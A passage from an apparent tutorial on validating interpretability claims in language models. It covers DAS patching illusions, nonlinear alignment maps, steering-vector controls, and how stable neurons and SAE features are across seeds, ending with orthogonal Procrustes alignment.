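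Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in fourteen language models, on the last state before the output. With the usual training objective, a typical direction moved the output between 1.64 and 3.00 times as far as replacing the entire input did, depending on the model. When they instead trained the directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the median deviation from that effect was 3.0%, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

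They found the same problem inside the network. In one test, they gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, a review containing "I cherished it". At the word "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole activation produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while patching only the learned direction produced 86%. Someone who saw only the 86% figure would think that most of the sentiment signal passed through that point. Nearly all of the excess disappeared when they held the model's later attention patterns fixed, so patching the direction had mainly worked by drawing more attention to the word.

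Across six small models, swapping activations along a learned direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Difference-of-means vectors, which involve no search for a large effect, stayed close to the whole activation's effect. *Linear Representations of Sentiment* reported that one learned sentiment direction scored 109.8% at a site where the whole activation must score exactly 100%. A re-run gave 114.7%, but with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the excess there may be due to chance.

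Comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole activation cannot establish that the direction is the right one, so researchers need several checks. The illusory direction in the three-unit network would pass this comparison because patching it has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation. In GPT-2, patching the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, even though Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the model uses that direction. Patching the whole activation may also have a weak effect because of redundancy elsewhere in the model.

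| Check | Result that should raise doubts | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole activation | Only the learned direction has an effect | Compares sizes, not directions |
| Patch the read and ignored parts separately | Neither part has much effect alone | Can reject a faithful direction or miss an illusory one |
| Test on new names, topics and sentence templates | The effect disappears | An illusory direction can generalise |
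| Find which components write to and read from the direction | None do on ordinary inputs | Requires some knowledge of the circuit |

The third check would not have exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2, because Makelov and colleagues measured its 46.7% effect on names, places and templates not used to find the direction. The check does help with directions trained on a single pair of facts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching in unrelated states as a control and combining patching with ablation.

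Choosing the location and search method carefully also helps. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream because signals from earlier components cannot bypass it at the same position. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and looks for subspaces that are as statistically independent as possible, instead of ones with large patching effects.

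### When the map can do anything

DAS is part of a wider approach called causal abstraction, in which an algorithm counts as a description of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding parts of the network. An alignment map φ specifies which parts correspond. To change a variable in the network, the researcher uses φ to convert an activation into new coordinates, replaces the coordinates assigned to that variable, and converts the result back with the inverse φ⁻¹. In DAS, φ is essentially a rotation, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions.

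Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task, under these conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
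- Every output is reachable from some activation in each layer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly speaking, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can assign it the value the algorithm would compute for that input, then convert a patched activation into one that produces the required output. A perfect alignment would therefore provide no evidence about how the network works.

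Their experiments show that a trained map can achieve this even in networks that cannot do the task. They used Pythia models on the same kind of name task as before, with an algorithm that records the order in which the names appear. The map, an invertible neural network, aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. However, only the trained models with 160 million or more parameters had learned the task.

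Restricting φ to linear maps changed the result. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map achieved near-perfect alignment both before and throughout training. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The linear result is therefore more informative, provided that the model represents the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues have no general argument that it must. They also caution that even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

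Testing on new inputs is another restriction, but the inputs have to differ from the training data in the right way. The flexible maps worked on new sentences that used names from the training set, but accuracy was low when the training and test sets had no names in common. For a sentiment claim, a researcher could hold out whole films or products, along with the words used to praise and criticise them, instead of splitting similar reviews at random.

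As with probes, a researcher can also plot alignment accuracy against the complexity of the map and repeat the analysis on random networks. If only a complicated map works, or if the map works equally well on a random network, the alignment is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. Restricting the map to one linear direction makes the claim more meaningful, but the MLP direction in GPT-2 also met that restriction, so researchers still need the comparison with the whole activation.

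## Steering: showing that the effect belongs to this direction

In steering, unlike patching, the researcher chooses how large a change to make, so large effects are easy to produce and hard to interpret. If a model writes cheerful text after someone adds a "positive sentiment" vector, the vector may represent positive sentiment or something that tends to accompany it, such as exclamation marks. It is also possible that any vector of that length might have had a similar effect. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to add other vectors of the same length in the same way.

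### How researchers build and scale the vector

Steering replaces an activation x with x + αv at a chosen layer, often at every token the model generates. The vector v is usually a difference-of-means vector, but it can also be a probe's weights or an SAE feature's direction. If v has length 1, α alone sets the size of the change.

The same α can be tiny in one model and huge in another. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the lengths of its steering vectors differed by three orders of magnitude across Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of similar width. Researchers therefore express strength relative to a quantity measured in the model, such as the highest score that a text reaches on v, the spread of ordinary scores, or the typical length of an activation. For a sentiment vector, the most informative quantity is the difference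 between the average scores of positive and negative texts.

In the invented two-neuron layer, those averages are 2.1 and −0.4, so adding 2.5 × v raises a negative review's score to about that of a typical positive one. Adding 26 times as much, 65 × v, moves "Two hours I want back" from (2, −2) to (41, 50) and raises its score to 64.6, while the highest score among the four reviews is 2.4. The model then generates text from an activation that no review would produce.

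A factor of 26 is realistic. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Llama model to translate from English into Spanish and a Qwen model to change verbs from present to past tense. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. Correct prompts gave each example its own answer, while shuffled prompts mixed up the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers built each steering vector from the outputs of selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens), averaged over 45 correct prompts, and added it at the last token of 64 new shuffled prompts.

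The table gives the effect on the right answer's margin, scaled so that 1 is the effect of patching in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and all later layers.

| Change at the chosen layer | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the correct prompt's activation | −0.015 | 0.014 |
| Add the steering vector at natural length | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Add the steering vector at full length | 0.824 | 0.544 |

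The full-length vectors were 26 times as long as the typical difference between a shuffled and a correct prompt in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. When scaled down to the length of that typical difference, they had almost no effect, and the correct prompt's own activation had almost none either. The steering therefore worked without restoring the state that the model reaches at that layer and token when it does the task unaided. The model may represent the task at other tokens or build it up over several layers.

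### Random vectors are an easy control

The most common control is a random vector of the same length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used it to test a vector meant to make Gemma-2-9B explain things by analogy. The analogy vector raised the main rating of the model's answers from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it unchanged. With the rank-based p-value used for random networks, a single random vector can't give a p below 0.5, and at least 19 are needed to reach 0.05.

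Beating even 19 random vectors is not hard, because in a high-dimensional space a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any direction of interest. The squares of a unit vector's cosines with d perpendicular axes sum to 1. For a random vector, each square therefore averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) reports similar values for unrelated directions in two models, about 0.017 and 0.014.

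A random vector of length 65 would therefore change the sentiment score by only about 1, and the scores for topic, formality and exclamation marks just as little. A vector with a larger effect could encode any of these, because the comparison shows only that the model responds more to its direction than to an arbitrary one.

Adding a random vector can change a model's output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of vectors that switch a model between Chinese and English, found that some larger Qwen models shifted noticeably towards English when given random vectors. The language vectors did better than the random ones in every comparison, but part of a switch to English may be the model's general response to any added vector.

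The length of the random vector matters too. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compares its language vectors with random vectors of length 1 in one test and of matching length in another. In the matched test, the language vectors scored 65.87, compared with 62.43 for the random vectors, and did better in 10 of 12 languages. Only that 3.4-point difference can be attributed to the particular direction, however much steering improved on the unsteered model.

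### Vectors for other concepts

A stricter control uses vectors built from real activations. Shih and colleagues rescaled four other vectors to the length of the steering vector. Two were differences between activations on correct and shuffled prompts from the same task, one was the steering vector for a different task, and one was random.

| Vector, all at the same length | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
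| Steering vector for the task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Three vectors built from activations | at most 0.085 | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random vector | at most 0.085 | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the vector for the task had much effect, but in Qwen all three alternatives did at least as well. Two of the alternatives came from the same task, so they might be expected to work, but the third was the vector for a different task, and it worked too. If the random vector had been the only comparison, the Qwen result would have looked specific (0.544 against 0.175).

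For a sentiment vector, good comparisons are vectors for other properties of the same reviews, such as topic, length, formality and exclamation marks. Another is a vector made from shuffled labels. The researcher assigns "positive" and "negative" to the reviews at random, recalculates the difference of means, and rescales it. The result reflects how activations on reviews normally vary, but not the distinction between praise and criticism. It is best to put equal numbers of truly positive reviews in both shuffled groups, because otherwise one group will have more of them by chance and the shuffled vector will contain some sentiment.

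Researchers can also test a specific rival explanation. The analogy vector might just have made Gemma write more plainly, so *From Geometry to Behavior* applied it to creative writing prompts that did not call for analogies. The answers became longer (57 tokens instead of 49) and contained more analogies, with no loss of fluency. A vector for plain writing would not make answers longer or add analogies.

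Even a vector that outperforms all the alternatives may be promoting certain words instead of changing the information the model uses. Shih and colleagues give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the model's internal value for one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's prediction changed to match.

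In the first version, steering produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, although at most about 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the directions that the edit used. To someone looking only at the output, steering would have seemed to do much the same thing as the edit.

A simpler version of this test suits sentiment. The experimenter asks the model to answer A for a positive review and B for a negative one, adds the vector, then repeats the test with the letters swapped. A vector that favoured A before the swap should favour B afterwards if it changes how the model judges the review, but will still favour A if it only promotes that letter. On their word tasks, Shih and colleagues found that unsteered models followed a similar change of labels, but part of the steering effect still favoured the old label.

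### Both signs, several strengths and readable text

If a vector stands for a concept, subtracting it should usually have the opposite effect to adding it. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be "social", meaning that it changed a relationship between characters. They then steered along the probe's direction while the model wrote, with 100 stories for each condition and strength. A language model that was not told the condition labelled the events.

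The table gives the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points. Strength is in standard deviations of ordinary scores on the direction.

| Strength | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −3.1 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

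At strengths of 16 and 32, adding the vector clearly raised the share of social events and subtracting it clearly lowered the share. The random vector also lowered the share, by 6.6 and 7.8 points, so some of the fall after subtraction may not be specific to this vector. The experiment used only one random vector, which is too few to estimate how much. At strengths of 1 and 2, which are within the normal range of scores, the vector had no detectable effect. The experiment therefore shows that OLMo responds to this direction when a researcher exaggerates it, but gives little evidence that OLMo relies on it when writing normally.

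The effect also extended beyond social events. Adding the vector at a strength of 16 lowered the share of events that changed a character's thoughts or feelings by 7.0 percentage points and the share that changed the physical world by 9.8. An event can belong to several types, so an increase in one type does not require the others to fall.

A pilot with the same method in Gemma shows why text quality needs checking. At a strength of 8, adding the vector lowered the share of social events by 11.7 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 13.9. The labelling model flagged 22 of 30 stories as degenerate after addition and 29 of 30 after subtraction. At a strength of 16, all the stories were degenerate and contained no events, so their share was counted as zero. A researcher who had only subtracted the vector and not read the stories might have reported that subtracting it suppresses social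 events.

Testing several strengths also shows whether the effect has a usable range. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capitals to imitating Marie Curie. As steering strength increased, the target behaviour usually became stronger and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout. Across their trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. It is better to publish the results at every strength tested, because an average over all strengths can make a useful vector look poor and a single well-chosen strength can make a fragile one look reliable.

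### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge and colleagues used steering to check Anthropic's claims that people can interpret the SAE features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and that these features can steer the model. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs that have about 32,000 features per layer.

The basic results held up. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the closer a sentence was to the topic. At a steering coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. At −2, it no longer named coffee among the parts of a Swedish breakfast that come from Brazil. Features for grief, hypothetical phrasing and lists also steered the model as their labels suggested.

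Other labels failed. A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" activated on the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues subtracted it, the model avoided the word "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral and wrote "casket" instead. A feature supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences also suppressed the word "exposure" in a passage about photography. In both cases, the steering effect matched the inputs that activated the feature, not the label. Near-misses are therefore as useful in steering tests as in activation tests, because a prompt about drinks would not have revealed the problem with "coff".

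The effects also depended on layer and strength. Steering tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and to have little effect in late ones. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee" but steered the model differently. Steering with a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at a coefficient of 2. The switch to soccer could come from general disturbance or from a broader concept of sport.

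Most of this evidence consists of individual completions, so it shows that such failures occur, but not how often. Anthropic had also found that moderate coefficients barely lowered Claude's score on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature with no effect would pass that test too, so the test must be paired with a measure of the intended change.

### When detection and control come apart

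*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for steering, using 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. The researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept on half of the instructions, then tested it on the other half.

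| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Probes and difference-of-means vectors detected concepts equally well, but the difference-of-means vectors steered more than twice as well. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

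A good probe can be a poor steering vector. Suppose one neuron carries sentiment plus some noise, and another carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second neuron from the first, which cancels the noise. Steering along the probe's weights therefore raises the first neuron but also lowers the second, which has nothing to do with sentiment. A difference-of-means vector would not change the second neuron, because its average is the same for positive and negative texts.

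A vector that introduces the concept but ruins the answer also scores badly, so the low steering scores do not show that the vectors had no specific effect. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE results partly to the automatically written labels.

A large separation between classes may not predict successful steering either. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 (p = 0.756) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong relationship is unlikely but a modest one is possible. The result is harder to interpret because the paper describes separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in behaviour ratings in another.

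Some vectors have the opposite effect to the one their detection results suggest. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, built difference-of-means vectors for individual attention heads in three models and tested each vector at more than 40 strengths, excluding strengths that damaged the output. One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour those answers less. The researchers looked for three clear cases of this kind for each of five concepts in each model, and selected 45 in total. Because they were searching for such vectors, this number doesn't indicate how common the vectors are.

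Similarly, a thermostat's reading rises when the room is warm, but forcing the reading up switches the heating off. An attention head might likewise detect a concept and cause later layers to suppress it, though Torop and colleagues do not establish the cause. They found that adding an inverted vector tended to lower the concept's scores in later heads. The sign of this change, measured before the model had written any text, correctly classified 82% of 90 vectors as inverted or ordinary. Flipping the sign of vectors classified as inverted improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

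An inverted vector, whose steering effect is the opposite of the one expected, is evidence that the model's output depends on the direction. It may also detect the concept well, but it would be wrong to say that the direction promotes the concept. A researcher who tests only the expected sign and stops when it fails would miss the inversion.

Averages can hide the same reversal in individual inputs. If three-quarters of reviews become 20 points more positive and a quarter become 20 points more negative, the average still rises by 10 points. Torop and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which, for some combinations of model, dataset and layer, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 3% and 50% of inputs. Tan and colleagues attributed this to spurious correlations. A study should therefore report the share of inputs on which steering had the intended effect,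 as well as the average.

The measure of success must also be independent of the vector. Gangloff steered models along vectors for mathematical concepts, then used the unsteered model to score the new text on the same vector. Steering text about a narrower concept with the vector for a broader one raised the score by up to 0.21 standard deviations, but a language model judge that compared the steered and unsteered texts detected no increase in the broader concept. Inserting one sentence about the concept raised the score by only 0.15, and the judge detected it. Steering had changed something in the text that raised the score, but not the mathematical content.

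Gangloff's explanation is that the direction for reading a concept can differ from the one for writing it. For most of the mathematical concepts, the cosine between the concept vector and the direction that most promotes the concept's name was about as small as the cosine between unrelated directions. For emotions, this cosine averaged 0.06 in one model and 0.09 in the other, which may be why emotion vectors steer more easily.

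### Vectors that favour the model's preferred answer

A vector can produce the intended result on most questions for a reason unrelated to its label. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens with vectors for correctness, safety and social bias. It defines an answer's basin as all the continuations that lead to that answer, and its mass as their total probability. For example, if a model can reach the answer 12 through three continuations with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the mass of 12 is 0.6. According to the hypothesis, the supposed correctness direction tracks mass. The right answer often has the greatest mass, so the two explanations usually make the same predictions.

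To separate correctness from probability mass, Yu and colleagues trained some probes only on questions where the correct answer had more mass than the wrong one, and others only on questions where it had less. The labels marked the correct answer in both cases. On the same test questions, the first group chose correct answers more often than a baseline that used the average log-probability of each answer's text, and the second group chose them less often than the baseline. This happened in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

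They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one with more mass. In a Qwen model, these probes chose the correct answer to 78% of school science questions, against 50% for the baseline, even though no training pair included a correct answer.

The researchers subtracted the average activation on wrong answers from the average on correct ones and added the resulting vector to Gemma-3-4B's activations. The vector gave more help to whichever answer already had more probability mass, whether correct or wrong, even though its sign stayed the same. A vector for correctness should favour the correct answer in both cases. The observed pattern is what would result from a vector that strengthens existing preferences.

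This is good evidence that a vector can work on most questions and still have the wrong label. The paper's subtitle, "We are not probing or steering concepts", is a much broader claim than the steering experiment supports, because the experiment covers one small model and two datasets. The hypothesis also applies less obviously to sentiment, because the continuation a model prefers is not always the positive one. But a researcher can easily adapt the test by sorting prompts according to whether the unsteered model leans towards praise or criticism, then checking that the sentiment vector increases praise in both groups.

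### Separating a specific effect from general disturbance

Using both signs makes it possible to estimate how much of a change is specific. Let E₊ be the change in the outcome when the researcher adds the vector, and E₋ the change when the researcher subtracts it. Then

specific effect = (E₊ − E₋) / 2

disturbance = (E₊ + E₋) / 2.

A concept's effect should reverse when the vector's sign is flipped, while damage to the model should look much the same either way. In the story experiment by Jung and colleagues, OLMo showed a specific effect of 20.7 points and a disturbance of −3.6 points at a strength of 16. In Gemma at a strength of 8, the specific effect was only 1.1 points and the disturbance was −12.8.

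The split is approximate because an outcome already close to 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. It also doesn't show which concept produced the specific effect, so the comparison vectors are still necessary. The table below applies the split to an invented experiment in which an unsteered model continues 40% of neutral openings with a positive review. Changes are in percentage points, and all vectors have the same length except the one in the last row. Random and shuffled-label vectors have no natural sign, so the table shows the one with the largest specific effect in either direction.

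| Vector | Added | Subtracted | Specific effect | Disturbance | Coherent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +30 | −26 | 28 | +2 | 94% |
| Random (largest of 19) | +2 | −4 | 3 | −1 | 95% |
| Shuffled labels (largest of 19) | +5 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Exclamation marks | +22 | −18 | 20 | +2 | 94% |
| Exclamation marks, sentiment removed | +3 | −1 | 2 | +1 | 95% |
| Sentiment, exclamation marks removed | +26 | −22 | 24 | +2 | 94% |
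| Sentiment at four times the strength | −13 | −33 | 10 | −23 | 35% |

The sentiment vector beats all 19 random vectors and all 19 shuffled-label vectors, so p is 1/20, or 0.05, for each comparison. The vector for exclamation marks is a stronger alternative, with a specific effect of 20 points. But if most reviews with exclamation marks are positive, both vectors will partly reflect both features.

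To find out which vector matters, the researcher subtracts from each vector its component along the other and rescales what is left. The exclamation mark vector then loses nearly all its effect, while the sentiment vector keeps 24 of its 28 points. This supports the sentiment label over the exclamation mark label.

In the last row, subtracting the vector lowers the share of positive reviews by 33 points, the largest change in the table. But adding the vector also lowers the share, and only 35% of the text is coherent, so most of the fall comes from damage to the model and is not good evidence that the direction controls sentiment.

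## Repeating the test across seeds and training checkpoints

A sentiment vector can pass every test described so far in one trained network and still be specific to that training run. To check whether the result holds across runs of the same training recipe, researchers repeat the test in models that differ only in seed, which changes the starting weights and usually the order of the training data. They first have to decide what counts as finding the same neuron or direction in another model.

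### What counts as the same unit

A neuron's index can't be used to find its counterpart in a run with a different seed. Swapping neurons 12 and 400 in an MLP block, together with all their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. So even if every run produces a sentiment neuron, there is no reason for it to be neuron 12 each time.

Other definitions work better. Two units have the same activation pattern if they respond to the same inputs, and the same function if changing them has the same effect on the output. Two directions may also coincide once a researcher maps one model's activation space onto the other's. These definitions can disagree. For instance, the reproduced sentiment neurons had the opposite sign to the original but carried the same information. A direction alone also doesn't determine an activation pattern. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and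 Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines an SAE unit's concept as the set of inputs that activate it, and that set depends on the unit's threshold as well as its direction.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five axes along which components of two models may correspond.

| Axis | What it would mean for a sentiment unit |
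|---|---|
| Functional | It does the same job in both models |
| Developmental | It appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It has the same geometry in weight or activation space |

Trott regards function as the minimum criterion for calling two components the same, and the other axes as additional evidence. Trott tried the scheme on attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes. The measure was the average share of a head's attention that went to the previous token, over ten English stories and 16 checkpoints.

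In all four model sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of text, but the location of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A test for a sentiment unit should therefore search every layer again in each new model, because a test of only the original layer could fail even though the unit exists in another layer.

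The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for models of different sizes 0.95. These correlations are slightly weaker evidence of agreement on timing than they seem, because most of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, and nearly any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also points out that the study measured only where the heads attend, so it did not test the functional axis.

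### Neurons with a counterpart in other runs

Comparing activation patterns doesn't require alignment, because a researcher can give both models the same text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this with 100 million tokens and five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They repeated the search after replacing the other models' neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. The difference between the two averages is the neuron's excess correlation. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeded 0.5.

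Suppose a neuron's best matches have correlations of 0.85, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.81, which average 0.81, and its best matches among the random mixtures average 0.26. Its excess correlation is 0.55, so it counts as universal. The test subtracts the random-mixture average because many combinations of neurons track common properties of text, such as frequent words, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that a second model has a neuron dedicated to the same property.

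Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.2%. Many of the neurons that passed were easy to interpret. Some responded to one word, some to a comma in the previous position, and some to a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded to the letter and to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues don't describe a family of sentiment neurons, although their automatic tests covered few abstract concepts.

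A randomly chosen neuron is therefore unlikely to have a close counterpart in another run. A neuron chosen for its clean responses is probably more likely to have one, because universal neurons tended to activate rarely and strongly, but the study includes no figure for sentiment neurons. If a sentiment neuron has no counterpart, the claim about the neuron fails, but a claim about a direction may still hold.

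*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) follows universal neurons through training, using five seeds of GPT-2 small, 5 million tokens, and checkpoints a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. The table gives the percentage of neurons that were universal at three thresholds.

| Checkpoint | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
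| 100,000 steps | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 steps | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 steps | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The number of neurons counted as universal depends far more on the threshold than on the checkpoint. Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists, so the finding that 1–5% of neurons are universal partly reflects the choice of 0.5. Most of the eventual total of universal neurons was already present at the first checkpoint, but that checkpoint came a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show when these neurons first appeared. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

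Nandan and colleagues also set universal neurons to zero and found that this changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing non-universal ones, with the largest effect in the first layer. This comparison is hard to interpret. The paper reports that zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed very little, but those are about 95% of the model's MLP neurons, and losing them should ruin its predictions. The comparison group may have been a smaller sample, but its size is unclear. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, as Gurnee and colleagues found, so zeroing them would have a large effect whatever they encoded. Random neurons with equally large weights would be a fairer control.

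### SAE features depend on a seed of their own

An SAE feature depends on two random seeds, the language model's and the SAE's. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the SAE's seed. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, then paired features across the two SAEs to make the paired vectors as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner, both for the vector that detects the feature and for the one that writes it back.

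Only 42% of the features were shared between SAEs trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had convincing labels. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would activate. A feature with a good label may therefore still be missing from a second SAE.

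In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in 5% or fewer. Removing stable features damaged the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

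An unstable feature may still reflect structure that another SAE captures with different features. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has a feature along the diagonal, (1, 1, 1)/√3. The diagonal has a cosine of only 0.58 with each axis, so a threshold of 0.7 would count it as new, although it lies entirely in the space that the three features span. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely recurred, but that the unstable features of one SAE occupied nearly the same subspace as those of another. They warn that shared subspaces do not explain every unstable feature.

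Whether a feature reappears is also a better null-model test than its label's score. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, while some labels still scored well. In a different type of SAE, more of the features were stable (81%), but it reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance instead of 89%.

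Researchers can check whether a candidate sentiment feature reappears by training several more SAEs on the same activations with different seeds, which takes far less compute than training another language model. If the feature doesn't reappear, the claim should be about a subspace or a difference-of-means vector rather than that feature. If it does, the evidence still comes from a single language model.

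### Rotating one model onto another

Raw directions from two models can't be compared, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Suppose a second seed represents the four film reviews exactly as the invented two-neuron layer does, but rotated by 90°, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The same rotation changes the old sentiment direction from v = (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6).

| Review | Second model's activation | Score on v | Score on the turned v |
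|---|---|---|---|
| "A lovely film" (positive) | (0, 3) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| "I laughed all evening" (positive) | (−3, 0) | −1.8 | 2.4 |
| "Two hours I want back" (negative) | (2, 2) | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| "The plot makes no sense" (negative) | (−1, −2) | −2.2 | −0.4 |

The old direction no longer sorts the reviews, but the turned one gives exactly the original scores. Because the cosine between v and the turned v is zero, a researcher who compared the two models' sentiment directions by cosine would wrongly conclude that they were unrelated.

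In practice nobody knows the rotation, but it is easy to estimate. Let each row of X be the first model's activation on some token, and the same row of Y the second model's activation on the same token, with the averages subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that makes ‖XR − Y‖ as small as possible without changing any lengths or angles. Expanding the square gives

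‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V preserve lengths and angles and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The last term is then largest when VᵀRᵀU is the identity matrix, so the solution is

R = UVᵀ.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that the method requires two spaces with the same number of dimensions, matching examples, and a relation between the spaces that is close to a rotation. Two seeds of one model automatically meet the first two conditions.

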